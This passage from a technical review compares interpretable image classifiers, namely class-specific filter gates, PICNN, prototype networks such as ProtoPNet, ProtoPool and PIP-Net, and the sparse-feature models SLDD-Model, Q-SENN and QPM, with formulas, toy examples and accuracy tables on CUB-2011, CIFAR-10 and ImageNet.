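On CIFAR-10, the average filter's mutual information score was 0.1119 with standard training and 0.1603 with the gate. This score can't exceed the uncertainty of the yes-or-no class label, which is 0.325 when one image in ten belongs to the class. The average therefore rose from about a third of the maximum to about half.

The ImageNet scores are harder to accept. Liang and colleagues report a rise from 0.5514 to 0.6259, but the maximum score for one class among 1,000 equally common classes is about 0.008. The reported scores therefore can't come from applying the definition to equal numbers of photographs from every class. Perhaps the calculation used photographs from only a few classes.

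### Masking the filters of a class

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a class depends on its own filters. In the CIFAR-10 network, they removed every filter whose gate entry for "plane" was above 0.5, and the network no longer recognised planes. In the ordinary network, they removed the 10 per cent of filters with the highest average activation for planes, and the network still recognised planes. The two networks differed in a similar way when they removed the filters of two classes.

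With the gate, the remaining filters can't substitute for the missing ones, so "the plane filters were active" accurately explains why the network classified an image as a plane. A reader still can't tell from this explanation whether those filters detected wings, sky or the overall shape.

### One cluster of filters per class

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PICNN*, group the filters into one cluster per class. Their matrix P contains probabilities, with p_yi as the probability that filter i belongs to the cluster of class y. For each photograph, they draw a random number ε_i between 0 and 1 for every filter and set

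z_i = 1 if p_yi ≥ ε_i, and z_i = 0 otherwise.

A second path through the network keeps the maps with z_i = 1 and blocks the others. In every training step, the loss is the cross-entropy of the ordinary path plus twice that of the masked path. Rounding to 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so z_i is written as p_yi + η_i, with the rounding term η_i treated as a constant. The gradient for z_i then applies directly to p_yi.

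If the correct label selects the mask, the network can infer that label from which maps are blocked. Guo and colleagues found that the loss on the masked path then fell quickly to zero, a trivial solution that does not require useful filters. They avoid this by sampling the mask's label from the network's predicted probabilities, which approach the correct label as training proceeds. The gate of Liang and colleagues uses the correct label, so it may allow the same shortcut.

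Guo and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They measured accuracy with all filters, with only the class's cluster of filters, and with all filters except that cluster.

| Training | All filters | Cluster only | Without cluster | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.952 | 0.588 | 0.950 | 0.191 |
| Gate | 0.830 | 0.505 | 0.659 | 0.132 |
| PICNN | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.333 | 0.243 |

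PICNN's clusters contain nearly everything the network needs to classify images. The comparison with standard training is less informative than it looks, because Guo and colleagues assigned the standard network's filters to clusters at random. PICNN's separation is also incomplete, since the network still correctly classified a third of the CIFAR-10 images, and 64 per cent of the images in a set of six animals, without the cluster for the image's class.

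In this test, the gate lowered both accuracy and the mutual information score, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues had found on the same dataset. The two groups used different networks. Guo and colleagues also started from weights trained on ImageNet, while Liang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network from scratch. Guo and colleagues designed a competing method, which is a reason for some caution about their result, but the gate's benefits do seem to depend on how it is trained.

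PICNN lost more accuracy on datasets with more classes. With 100 classes (CIFAR-100), accuracy fell from 0.755 to 0.724, and with 200 (TinyImageNet), from 0.619 to 0.555. The number of filters is also a difficulty. Guo and colleagues used 12.8 filters per class on CIFAR-10. At that rate, CUB-2011 would need 2,560 filters, compared with QPM's 50.

### From one class to one concept

Guo and colleagues consider a filter interpretable if it aligns with a class-level concept. A filter that fires on all cats and nothing else qualifies, and in one sense it is monosemantic, since "cat" is a property that people recognise. But it is open to Norrenbrock and colleagues' objection to representing a class by itself. If the filter instead responds to something about cats, we can't tell from class labels whether that is one property or several. Prototype networks that give each class its own stored image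 parts face a similar problem.

The mutual information score doesn't measure whether a filter matches a single human concept either. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a filter fires on every cardinal and no other bird. It gets the maximum score of 0.325. It gets the same score if it fires on red plumage in half the photographs of cardinals and on trays of sunflower seeds in the other half. If five of the ten classes have crests, a filter that detects crests perfectly scores only 0.075, less than the average filter in Liang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The score penalises a filter for detecting a concept that several classes share, but not for mixing different concepts within one class. A later measure, Class-Independence, rewards filters for detecting shared concepts.

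In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) train each interpretable filter to encode one part of an object, without labels for the parts. According to Guo and colleagues, the original 2018 version could represent only parts in roughly round areas. A later version, the compositional network, allowed regions of any shape. Researchers still need a separate method to find out which part a filter detects.

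When Guo and colleagues ran the compositional network on CIFAR-10, it was slightly more accurate than the standard network (0.955 against 0.952), but its mutual information score was much lower (0.067 against 0.191). The score was also lower on their two other small datasets. This is expected if the compositional network's filters detect parts, because a filter for eyes should respond to many kinds of animal. A method can therefore make filters more like concepts while making them less class-specific.

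Liang and colleagues offer localisation as evidence that their filters are easier to interpret. They compared the area where a single filter was most active with the outline of the animal. For cats, the average overlap was 0.47 with the gate and 0.38 with standard training. But the outline covers the whole animal, so a filter that responds to all of the cat scores higher than one that responds only to its ears.

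### Whether networks need class-selective filters

If accurate networks relied on class-specific filters anyway, reserving filters would merely strengthen an arrangement they already use. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by computing an index for each unit:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its strongest class, and μ_rest is its average over all the others. The index is 1 for a unit that fires for only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all. The perfect crest filter would have an index of 0.38.

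They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the test loss increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the increase, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to increase the loss less. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. In a network trained on ImageNet, highly selective filters were again no more important than others.

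Removing one filter can sharply lower a network's accuracy on a few classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, examined a network that sorts scenes into 365 classes and has a filter that fires on beds. Removing that filter lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms. For more than half the filters in the same layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 per cent in at least one class. Removing a more selective filter tended to cause a larger drop in the class it affected most.

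The bed filter also shows how one recognisable concept can help a network recognise several classes. Another filter responded to trade signs on a white background, and removing it harmed recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Zhou and colleagues found that class selectivity predicted a filter's largest effect on a single class better than the filter's match with a labelled concept did. They take this to mean that filters aligned with concepts contribute to many classes. Morcos and colleagues had not measured selectivity for such concepts and left open whether their result applied to it.

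Removing a filter from a finished network has a further weakness, because other filters may duplicate its role. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that removed many units together, with results that suggested a mild benefit from selectivity. Even that can't show whether a network needs to learn selective filters in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training loss to

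L = CE(p) − α × (average selectivity).

A positive α rewards selective filters, and a negative α discourages them. On Tiny ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered a ResNet18's average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet even at the smallest positive α they tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25 per cent.

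These results agree with the drops in accuracy that Liang and colleagues found on ImageNet and that Guo and colleagues found with 100 and 200 classes. They are harder to reconcile with the results on CIFAR-10, where PICNN made filters class-specific with almost no loss of accuracy, while rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even more than on Tiny ImageNet. The number of layers affected may not explain the difference. Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity in every convolutional layer, whereas PICNN changes only the last, but they got similar results when they applied their term to only the last three layers. The form of the extra term may matter more. PICNN's term is a classification loss, so class-specific filters lower it only if they help the masked network classify, whereas the selectivity index rewards them whether or not they help.

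A network penalized for selectivity could also keep its class information by moving it from single filters to combinations of filters. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted sums of features with the highest selectivity. Across the whole network, these sums became less selective as the penalty grew, so the network had not simply moved the information. In the last two convolutional layers, however, their selectivity hardly changed. Some combinations of the final features must distinguish the classes for the decision layer to work, even when no single filter does.

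## Prototype networks: from class-owned to shared parts

When a filter responds to only one class, a reader still can't tell which part of the photograph it detects. To show this, prototype networks tie each feature to a small patch of a training photograph. The feature's value measures how closely any part of a new photograph resembles that patch. An explanation for "cardinal" can then place a cardinal's head from the training set beside the head in the new photograph.

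*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet). (The concept whitening paper is by a different Chen and colleagues, though Cynthia Rudin worked on both.) ProtoPNet gives each class its own prototypes, while most later designs share prototypes across classes.

### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a vector z of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes per class, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB-2011. A prototype p is a vector of the same length as z, so the network can compute the squared distance ‖z − p‖² between them. It converts the distance to the nearest cell into a similarity score:

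g_p = max over cells z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)].

The constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is exact. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2. These scores are the features that the decision layer adds up.

In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against the prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head (squared distance about 0.02) and 1.447 against the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head (about 0.31). Both prototypes show a sparrow's head, but the network has learned to place them far enough apart to distinguish the species.

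### Why each prototype belongs to one class

Training starts with fixed decision weights. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The loss is

L = CE + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep,

where CE is the cross-entropy. For each photograph, let d_own be the smallest squared distance between any cell and any prototype of the correct class, and let d_other be the smallest distance to any prototype of another class. The cluster cost Clst is the average of d_own, and the separation cost Sep is minus the average of d_other. Training therefore pulls some part of each photograph towards a prototype of its own class and pushes all parts away from the prototypes of other classes.

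Suppose the cardinal has a crest prototype, and the crest in a photograph of a blue jay lies at a squared distance of 0.01 from it. The resulting score of 4.6 raises the cardinal's logit by 4.6 and lowers the jay's by 2.3. The separation cost also penalises the match. Training can reduce both penalties by moving the jay's crest elsewhere in feature space, near a prototype that belongs to the jay. The network then has two crest prototypes, and nothing in its structure shows that they represent the same thing.

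Chen and colleagues wanted prototypes to represent concepts that are characteristic of one class and absent from the others. But many species in the dataset share parts, so this aim leads to near-duplicate prototypes. For example, Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow each get their own eye prototype.

Before projection, a prototype is an abstract vector with no picture attached. Projection replaces it with the nearest cell vector from the training photographs of its class, and the image region that vector came from becomes the prototype's illustration. Chen and colleagues proved that projection can't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, the lead must be at least 13.9 points. In one of their examples, a woodpecker's head contributes 6.5 points, so the guarantee covers only clear-cut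 predictions.

A final step adjusts only the decision weights. A penalty drives the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is not a jay, because it has a cardinal's crest".

On cropped photographs from CUB-2011, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. It was more accurate with two older networks, by 1.5 points with VGG16 and 2.9 points with VGG19.

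### Merging prototypes after training

Chen and colleagues noticed that the nearest patches to some prototypes came from several classes. They regarded these prototypes as mostly background and proposed removing them. In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) found that about 30 per cent of the removed prototypes showed significant parts of the object. Prototypes were pruned because they matched several classes, but such matches could also be a sign of a shared concept.

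ProtoPShare starts with a trained ProtoPNet and merges similar prototypes from different classes. Distance in feature space is a poor guide to similarity here, because the separation cost has pushed related prototypes apart. Rymarczyk and colleagues instead compare the scores that two prototypes p and q produce on the training photographs:

similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σ_x (g_p(x) − g_q(x))².

Two prototypes count as similar if they give high scores to the same photographs and low scores to the same others, regardless of how far apart their vectors are.

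Take one photograph of a cardinal and one of a jay, and four prototypes with these invented scores:

| Prototype | Owner | Score on cardinal | Score on jay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crest | cardinal | 4 | 3 |
| B: crest | jay | 3 | 4 |
| C: blue wing | jay | 1 | 4 |
| D: red breast | cardinal | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences between A and B sum to 1 + 1 = 2, so their similarity is 0.5. No other pair has a similarity above 0.25. ProtoPShare therefore deletes A and adds A's decision weights to B's. If each prototype had a weight of 1 for its owner and 0 for the other class, B now has a weight of 1 for both classes.

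Before the merge, the cardinal photograph gives the cardinal class 4 + 4 = 8 points and the jay class 3 + 1 = 4. Afterwards, the cardinal gets 3 + 4 = 7 and the jay still gets 4, so the cardinal's lead shrinks from 4 points to 3. The jay's lead on the jay photograph shrinks by the same amount. The shared crest adds equally to both classes, so only colour now separates them. Merging keeps one of the two vectors unchanged instead of averaging them, so B doesn't respond to anything new. But the explanation for a cardinal now shows a picture of a jay's crest.

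In the real network, the method merged eighteen prototypes from seventeen classes into one that represents a belly brighter than the wings. Shared prototypes also show which classes resemble each other. Among the cars in a second dataset, the Audi S5 Coupe shares four prototypes with the Audi S5 Convertible and none with the Acura RL Sedan.

Rymarczyk and colleagues merged a small percentage of the prototypes at a time and retrained the decision layer after each step. With a ResNet-34, they reduced 2,000 prototypes to 400 and reached 74.7 per cent accuracy on CUB-2011. A ProtoPNet that started with only 400 prototypes, two per class, reached 72.6 per cent, and a network that shared 400 prototypes among all classes from the start reached 68.3 per cent. Merging was the most accurate of these ways to get a small set, but it still lowered accuracy, since a full-sized ProtoPNet on a ResNet-34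 reaches about 79 per cent.

### Learning which classes share a prototype

The same group then removed the separate merging phase. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, in which all classes share one pool of prototypes. Each class has ten slots, and each slot holds a probability distribution over the pool. With 200 classes and 202 prototypes, a prototype fills about ten slots on average.

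A slot should end up with a single prototype, but a hard choice has no useful gradient. ProtoPool therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the slot's numbers, divides them by a temperature τ and applies softmax. Without the noise, a prototype whose number is larger by 1 than another's gets 2.7 times the weight at τ = 1 and about 22,000 times the weight at τ = 0.1. At low temperatures, nearly all of the slot's weight is on one prototype, but training can still adjust the choice. An extra penalty makes two slots of one class less likely to end up with the same prototype. Projection can use a patch from any of the classes that share the prototype.

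ProtoPool also changes the similarity score by subtracting a prototype's average similarity over the grid from its maximum. A prototype that matches blue sky in every cell then scores close to zero, while one that matches a striped wing in a single cell keeps a high score.

ProtoTree (Nauta et al., 2021) arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point has a prototype, and the network sends a photograph down one branch or the other depending on how strongly that prototype is present. All the classes below a branching point share its prototype. The drawback is that an explanation can list only prototypes that are absent from the photograph. In an example from Rymarczyk and colleagues, the tree classifies a bird as a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, although many other species lack them too.

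### Prototypes without stored vectors

PIP-Net, a 2023 design also by Nauta and colleagues, treats each channel of the last feature map as a prototype (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*). It stores no prototype vectors. A softmax across the channels in each cell encourages each image patch to belong to exactly one prototype. A channel's largest value across the grid then shows, from 0 to 1, how strongly its prototype is present.

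The network first learns these prototypes without class labels. It receives two altered versions of the same photograph, for example with different colours. The alignment loss for a patch is −log(z′ · z″), where z′ and z″ are the patch's softmax values in the two versions. With only two prototypes, values of (0.9, 0.1) in both versions give a loss of 0.20. The loss is 1.71 if the second version gives (0.1, 0.9) instead, and 0.69 if both give (0.5, 0.5). It is lowest when the network confidently assigns both versions of the patch to the same prototype. Another term ensures that every prototype appears somewhere in a training batch, since otherwise the network could assign every patch to one prototype.

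PIP-Net then trains for classification, with decision weights that can't be negative. The class scores during this phase have the form log((sω)² + 1), where s is a prototype's presence and ω its weight. This favours a few large weights over many small ones, and the network stops using prototypes that aren't needed for any class. Because the first phase doesn't use class labels, PIP-Net has no counterpart to the separation cost, and any number of classes can use a prototype. QPM is stricter and gives every class a fixed number of features.

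### What sharing costs

The table compares these models on CUB-2011. The first two groups come from the ProtoPool paper and the last from Schlinge and colleagues. TesNet is another network with class-owned prototypes. iNaturalist is a large collection of wildlife photographs, so a network trained on it starts with an advantage on birds.

| Underlying network | Model | Prototypes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
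| ResNet-34 | ProtoPNet (owned) | 1,655 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-34 | TesNet (owned) | 2,000 | 82.7 |
| ResNet-34 | ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7 |
| ResNet-34 | ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3 |
| ResNet-50, iNaturalist | ProtoTree | 202 | 82.2 |
| ResNet-50, iNaturalist | ProtoPool | 202 | 85.5 |
| ResNet-50, retrained in 2025 | ProtoPNet (owned) | 2,000 | 70.2 |
| ResNet-50, retrained in 2025 | ProtoPool | 205 | 67.3 |
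| ResNet-50, retrained in 2025 | PIP-Net | 858 | 74.0 |

Rymarczyk and colleagues' claim that ProtoPool is the most accurate model on the birds holds only for the version pretrained on iNaturalist. With the same ResNet-34 backbone, TesNet was 2.4 points more accurate than ProtoPool, using ten times as many prototypes. ProtoPool was slightly more accurate than ProtoPNet in the original results, but less accurate when Schlinge and colleagues retrained both. On cars, their retrained ProtoPool reached 83.3 per cent accuracy with 201 prototypes, while ProtoPNet reached 82.6 per cent with 1,960. They suggest that cars share simple parts such as tyres, while the parts that bird species share are more complex.

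The 2025 accuracies are lower than those in the original papers because Schlinge and colleagues trained all the models under the same conditions, which were not ideal for any of them. For PIP-Net they used a 7 by 7 grid instead of the original 28 by 28, which probably explains most of its 8 per cent shortfall. PIP-Net still ranked first on all four of their datasets.

PIP-Net also activated the fewest prototypes. On a typical bird photograph, 68 of its prototypes scored more than a tenth of the highest score, compared with 168 for ProtoPool and 1,348 for ProtoPNet. Most of ProtoPNet's active prototypes have almost no weight for the predicted class, but a reader can't tell from the scores alone which ones matter.

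A drawback of sharing was that prototypes showed more of the background in the bird photographs. ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped the background most and ProtoPNet's least. Schlinge and colleagues find this unsurprising, since many classes have backgrounds in common. For example, several gull species can share a prototype of water as easily as one of a beak. ProtoPool's modified similarity score was meant to prevent this, but apparently it wasn't enough. ProtoPool focused better on the animal in photographs of more varied animals, so the problem depends on the dataset.

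None of the three models reliably linked a prototype to one part of the bird. A prototype often seemed to show one coherent thing in a single photograph but usually corresponded to several across the test set. This was also true of ProtoPNet, so restricting each prototype to one class did not limit it to one concept.

### Similar to the network, similar to a person

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, lists the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: its decision layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The last reason assumes that a person would also see patches with similar vectors as similar in the relevant respect. Hoffmann and colleagues questioned this in 2021, because an ordinary, uninterpretable network computes the vectors. They also found that small adversarial changes and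 compression artefacts in a photograph could disrupt ProtoPNet's comparisons.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested the assumption on ProtoViT, a recent prototype network built on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on CUB-2011, then searched photographs of cars for the patches whose vectors were closest to each bird prototype. They replaced all the bird prototypes with these car patches and retrained the decision layer. The network still had to recognise only birds, unlike a classifier for CUBCars.

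With the best of three underlying transformers, accuracy on birds fell only from 87.2 to 85.7 per cent. With the other two, it fell from 86.1 to 83.6 per cent and from 84.5 to 77.8 per cent. But the explanations were now absurd. The network recognised a least auklet mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. It also matched black wings to black car doors and blue buntings to blue cars.

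Baniecki and Biecek chose each car patch for its closeness to a bird prototype, which helps explain the high accuracy. When they instead used cars for the projection step during training, accuracy was between 68.6 and 77.1 per cent. Choosing close patches therefore preserved much of what the original vectors detected while changing the pictures attached to them. This shows that neither good accuracy nor projection onto a real photograph guarantees that a picture conveys what its prototype detects, though it doesn't prove that the original bird pictures were misleading.

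Some of the matches are reasonable. Buntings and cars can share the concept of blue, as cardinals and convertibles share red in the other example. A viewer can propose roundness, brightness or contrast as the link between the eye and the headlight, but the picture doesn't show which one the network used. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to find a resemblance once an explanation prompts them to look for one. This tendency is stronger when the picture shows another bird than when it shows a car, so an error there is harder to notice.

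To test ProtoPShare's similarity measure, Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 57 people two pairs of prototypes, one chosen by that measure and one by distance in feature space, and asked which pair was more consistent. Of 285 answers, 195 favoured the new measure, 61 favoured distance and 29 were undecided. The study didn't test whether people could predict the network's behaviour or spot its mistakes. HIVE, a larger 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, compared how people use explanations from prototype networks and from heat maps. Schlinge and colleagues cite it as evidence that confirmation bias makes it hard for users to judge predictions correctly, and conclude that the models are not yet reliable enough to assist human decisions.

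Researchers have proposed several fixes. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) leaves ProtoPNet unchanged and adds an explanation of why the network considers a patch similar to a prototype, based on how changes to the image affect the match. For the headlight, this could help separate colour from shape. A later network by Pach and colleagues processes colour separately from other visual features and aligns prototypes with parts of the object. ProtoPDebug instead lets people correct prototypes through feedback.

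PIP-Net's training on altered photographs is also a repair, since it teaches the network to treat two views as alike when a person would. The car substitution can't be applied to PIP-Net, which has no stored vectors to replace. But that doesn't show that PIP-Net's similarity matches human similarity, and the mixed prototypes that Schlinge and colleagues found suggest the match is only partial.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototypes are useful pictures for questioning a network but don't alone make it interpretable. They favour concept bottleneck models, because a person can compare a label such as "hooked beak" directly with the photograph. ProtoPNet needs only class labels, so switching to a bottleneck normally means collecting concept labels as well. Some newer bottleneck models avoid this by generating the list of concepts automatically, but Baniecki and Biecek suggest that this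 step could be manipulated.

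## Representing many classes with a few shared features

PIP-Net allows any number of classes to share a prototype, but most of its prototypes are used by only a few. When Norrenbrock and colleagues trained it on CUB-2011 for comparison with QPM, it used 731 prototypes in total and about 12 for each of the 200 species, so each prototype was shared by about three species on average. Some prototypes responded almost entirely to one species. The same group, based mainly at Leibniz University Hannover, has built a series of classifiers that need no concept labels and force classes to share features by limiting the network's total number of features.

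### Why two limits are necessary

*Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) keeps explanations short by limiting each class to an average of five features, citing a 1956 estimate that people can consider about seven things at once.

This limit alone produces class detectors. The network has only five features to distinguish each species from 199 others, and the most useful feature for this is one that fires only for that species. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, enough to give each species ten of its own. With only the limit per class, the trained networks used between 719 and 912 features. Five features for each of 200 species make at most 1,000 links between features and species, so the average feature was linked to at most 1.4 species.

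The second limit keeps the total number of features well below the number of classes. With 50 features, each one serves 20 species on average, or 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. There are still plenty of ways to tell the classes apart, because the number of possible sets of five is

50! / (5! × 45!) = 2,118,760.

Ten features would give 252 different sets of five, enough for 200 bird species. But each feature would then be assigned to about half the species, and the network would have to find ten visible properties that divide the birds this way. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that accuracy falls slowly as the total number of features shrinks, then steeply below a threshold that depends on the dataset.

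The two limits fix only the average. A single feature could still serve one species if others served more than 20.

Nearly all the loss of accuracy comes from limiting the total number of features. On CUB-2011, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 86.6 per cent. Accuracy was 86.5 per cent with five features per class and no limit on the total, and 84.0 per cent when the total was limited to 50. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76.1 per cent for the ordinary network, 76.7 per cent with only the per-class limit, and 72.8 per cent with the total also limited to 50.

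### The SLDD-Model

The classifier in *Take 5* is the SLDD-Model, short for "sparse low-dimensional decision". Building it takes four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, with an extra loss that encourages different features to respond to different places.
2. Select 50 features, one at a time, with glm-saga, an algorithm that fits linear classifiers while penalising large or numerous weights.
3. Use glm-saga again to compute a decision layer with about five nonzero weights per class.
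4. Fix this layer and train the rest of the network, so that the features adapt to the classes they serve.

Fine-tuning, the last step, matters most on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy from 44.8 to 72.8 per cent. The original features were not suited to so few links, and fine-tuning changed what they detect.

The extra loss in step 1 is the Feature Diversity Loss. When a class has only five features, two that respond to the same thing waste a place. Let S_d(i) be the softmax of feature d's map over its cells i. For the predicted class c, the loss is

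L_div = −Σ_i max_d [ S_d(i) × (f_d / max f) × (|W_cd| / ‖W_c‖) ].

The second and third factors increase the influence of features that are active and have large weights for the class. Suppose a class has two equally active features with equal weights, so that the third factor is 0.71, and each map places 0.9 of its total in one of two cells and 0.1 in the other. If both maps peak in the same cell, the loss is −0.71 × (0.9 + 0.1) = −0.71. If they peak in different cells, the loss is −0.71 × (0.9 + 0.9) = −1.27, which is better because it is lower.

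With 50 features, the loss raised accuracy on the birds from 83.4 to 84.0 per cent. However, it separates concepts only indirectly, by separating their locations. A beak's colour and shape are two concepts in the same place, so the loss discourages a class from using both.

### Q-SENN and equal weights

The SLDD-Model's weights can take any value, so a shared feature can still act as a class detector. Suppose a crest feature has a weight of 3 for the cardinal and 0.5 for the jay. If its value rises from 1 to 2, its contribution to the cardinal's lead over the jay grows from 2.5 to 5 points. Training then rewards the feature for firing more strongly on cardinals than on jays. If the two weights were equal, as they are for the merged crest prototype in ProtoPShare, the feature would contribute nothing to the lead at any value.

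*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) allows only three weights: −α, 0 and α. It keeps the largest weights that glm-saga finds, five per class on average, and replaces the size of each with the average, α. A feature can then count for or against a class. For example, a dog breed might have a positive weight for "four-legged" and a negative one for "feline".

Q-SENN also repeats the assignment and fine-tuning several times. Norrenbrock and colleagues reason that features become more general when they have to work for several classes, that this makes links based on accidental correlations less useful, and that the next round then removes those links. They tested this on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB-2011 in which each species has its own type of background in the training photographs but a random one in the test photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 39.4 per cent accuracy,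 the SLDD-Model 64.1 and Q-SENN 67.3.

In both models, the number of features still varied from class to class. Classes are harder to compare if one has three features and another has seven, and when a class has few features, those features tend to be more specific to it.

### QPM's optimisation problem

QPM avoids this by fixing the number at five, and it replaces the step-by-step selection with a single optimisation problem. Let s_d be 1 if the model keeps feature d and 0 otherwise, and let W_cd be 1 if class c uses feature d and 0 otherwise. Norrenbrock and colleagues maximise

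Z = Z_A + Z_R + Z_B, where

Z_A = Σ_c Σ_d a_cd W_cd s_d,

Z_R = −Σ_d Σ_e r_de s_d s_e,

Z_B = Σ_d b_d s_d.

The constraints are

- Σ_d s_d = 50, so the model keeps 50 features;
- Σ_d W_cd s_d = 5 for every class c;
- Σ_d W_cd W_c′d s_d < 5 for every two classes c and c′, so no two classes have the same set.

The constants come from the ordinary network and its training photographs. The constant a_cd is the correlation between feature d's value and a label that is 1 for photographs of class c and 0 for all others. Z_A therefore rewards linking a class to features that already tend to be high for it.

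The number r_de measures how redundant features d and e are. It is the cosine similarity between their lists of class correlations, with negative and small values set to zero. Z_R subtracts a penalty when the model keeps two very similar features.

The number b_d is larger when feature d responds to a small area. Norrenbrock and colleagues compute it by averaging the peak of the softmaxed map across photographs, giving more weight to those where the feature is strong. Replacing b_d with a term that favours features near the centre of the image raised accuracy on uncropped TravelingBirds photographs from 64.7 to 68.9 per cent.

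### A toy assignment

Return to the cardinal, jay, red convertible and blue van, with equally many photographs of each. The ordinary network has eight features that are either 0 or 1: crest, wheel, red, blue and a separate detector for each class. The correlations a_cd for the first five are:

| Class | Crest | Wheel | Red | Blue | Cardinal detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 0.577 | −0.577 | 0.577 | −0.577 | 1 |
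| Blue jay | 0.577 | −0.577 | −0.577 | 0.577 | −0.333 |
| Convertible | −0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | −0.577 | −0.333 |
| Van | −0.577 | 0.577 | −0.577 | 0.577 | −0.333 |

Each class needs two features. If the model can keep all eight features, every class has its own detector and one shared feature, so Z_A is 4 × (1 + 0.577) = 6.31.

Suppose the model can keep only four features. With crest, wheel, red and blue, every class has two features that fit it, and Z_A is 8 × 0.577 = 4.62. If we replace the crest feature with the cardinal detector, the cardinal's total rises from 1.15 to 1.58. But blue is now the only feature that fits the jay, so its second feature has to be one that doesn't fit. The least bad choice is the cardinal detector, at −0.333, which lowers the jay's total from 1.15 to 0.24. Z_A falls to 4.13. Each additional detector lowers the best possible Z_A by 0.49, to 2.67 with four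 detectors.

The four shared features are therefore the best choice, with the same 0/1 table as in the original four-class example. Only the limit on the total changed the answer.

The other two terms matter when features are redundant. Suppose there were a ninth feature, "feathers", that also fires on both birds but covers the whole body. Its correlations would be the same as the crest's, so Z_A couldn't distinguish between them. Keeping both would add a 2-point penalty through Z_R, because Z_R counts the pair in both orders. If the average peak is 0.9 for the crest and 0.25 for the feathers, Z_B favours the crest.

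### Solving the real problem

With 2,048 features and 200 classes, there are too many options to list, so Norrenbrock and colleagues use a commercial solver, Gurobi. They first require only the correct total number of links, then add the constraints that the solution breaks and solve again. This usually takes under four hours for the birds and about 11 for ImageNet. A three-day search found solutions with a Z about 0.5 per cent higher, but Z only estimates what will work after fine-tuning, and the resulting networks were 0.1 percentage points less accurate.

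Norrenbrock and colleagues then fine-tune the network for 40 epochs with the 0/1 layer fixed. A feature that was at first only weakly correlated with some of its 20 species has to become useful for recognizing all of them. Giving every class exactly five features helps. When they required only an average of five, accuracy on the birds fell from 85.1 to 84.3 per cent, though on cars it hardly changed.

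The table shows their results with a ResNet-50. They cropped the bird photographs to the bird and retrained the competing models.

| Model | Features in total (birds) | Features per class (birds) | CUB-2011 | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| PIP-Net | 731 | 12 | 82.0 | 86.5 | – |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 79.4 | 87.5 | – |
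| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

QPM is 1.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network on the birds and 1.9 points less accurate on ImageNet, but it uses about a fortieth of the features. Its lead over the two earlier models is small, and the SLDD-Model was slightly more accurate on the birds with a ResNet-34 (83.2 against 83.0 per cent) and with a small Swin Transformer. QPM's clearer advantage is that its classes are easier to compare.

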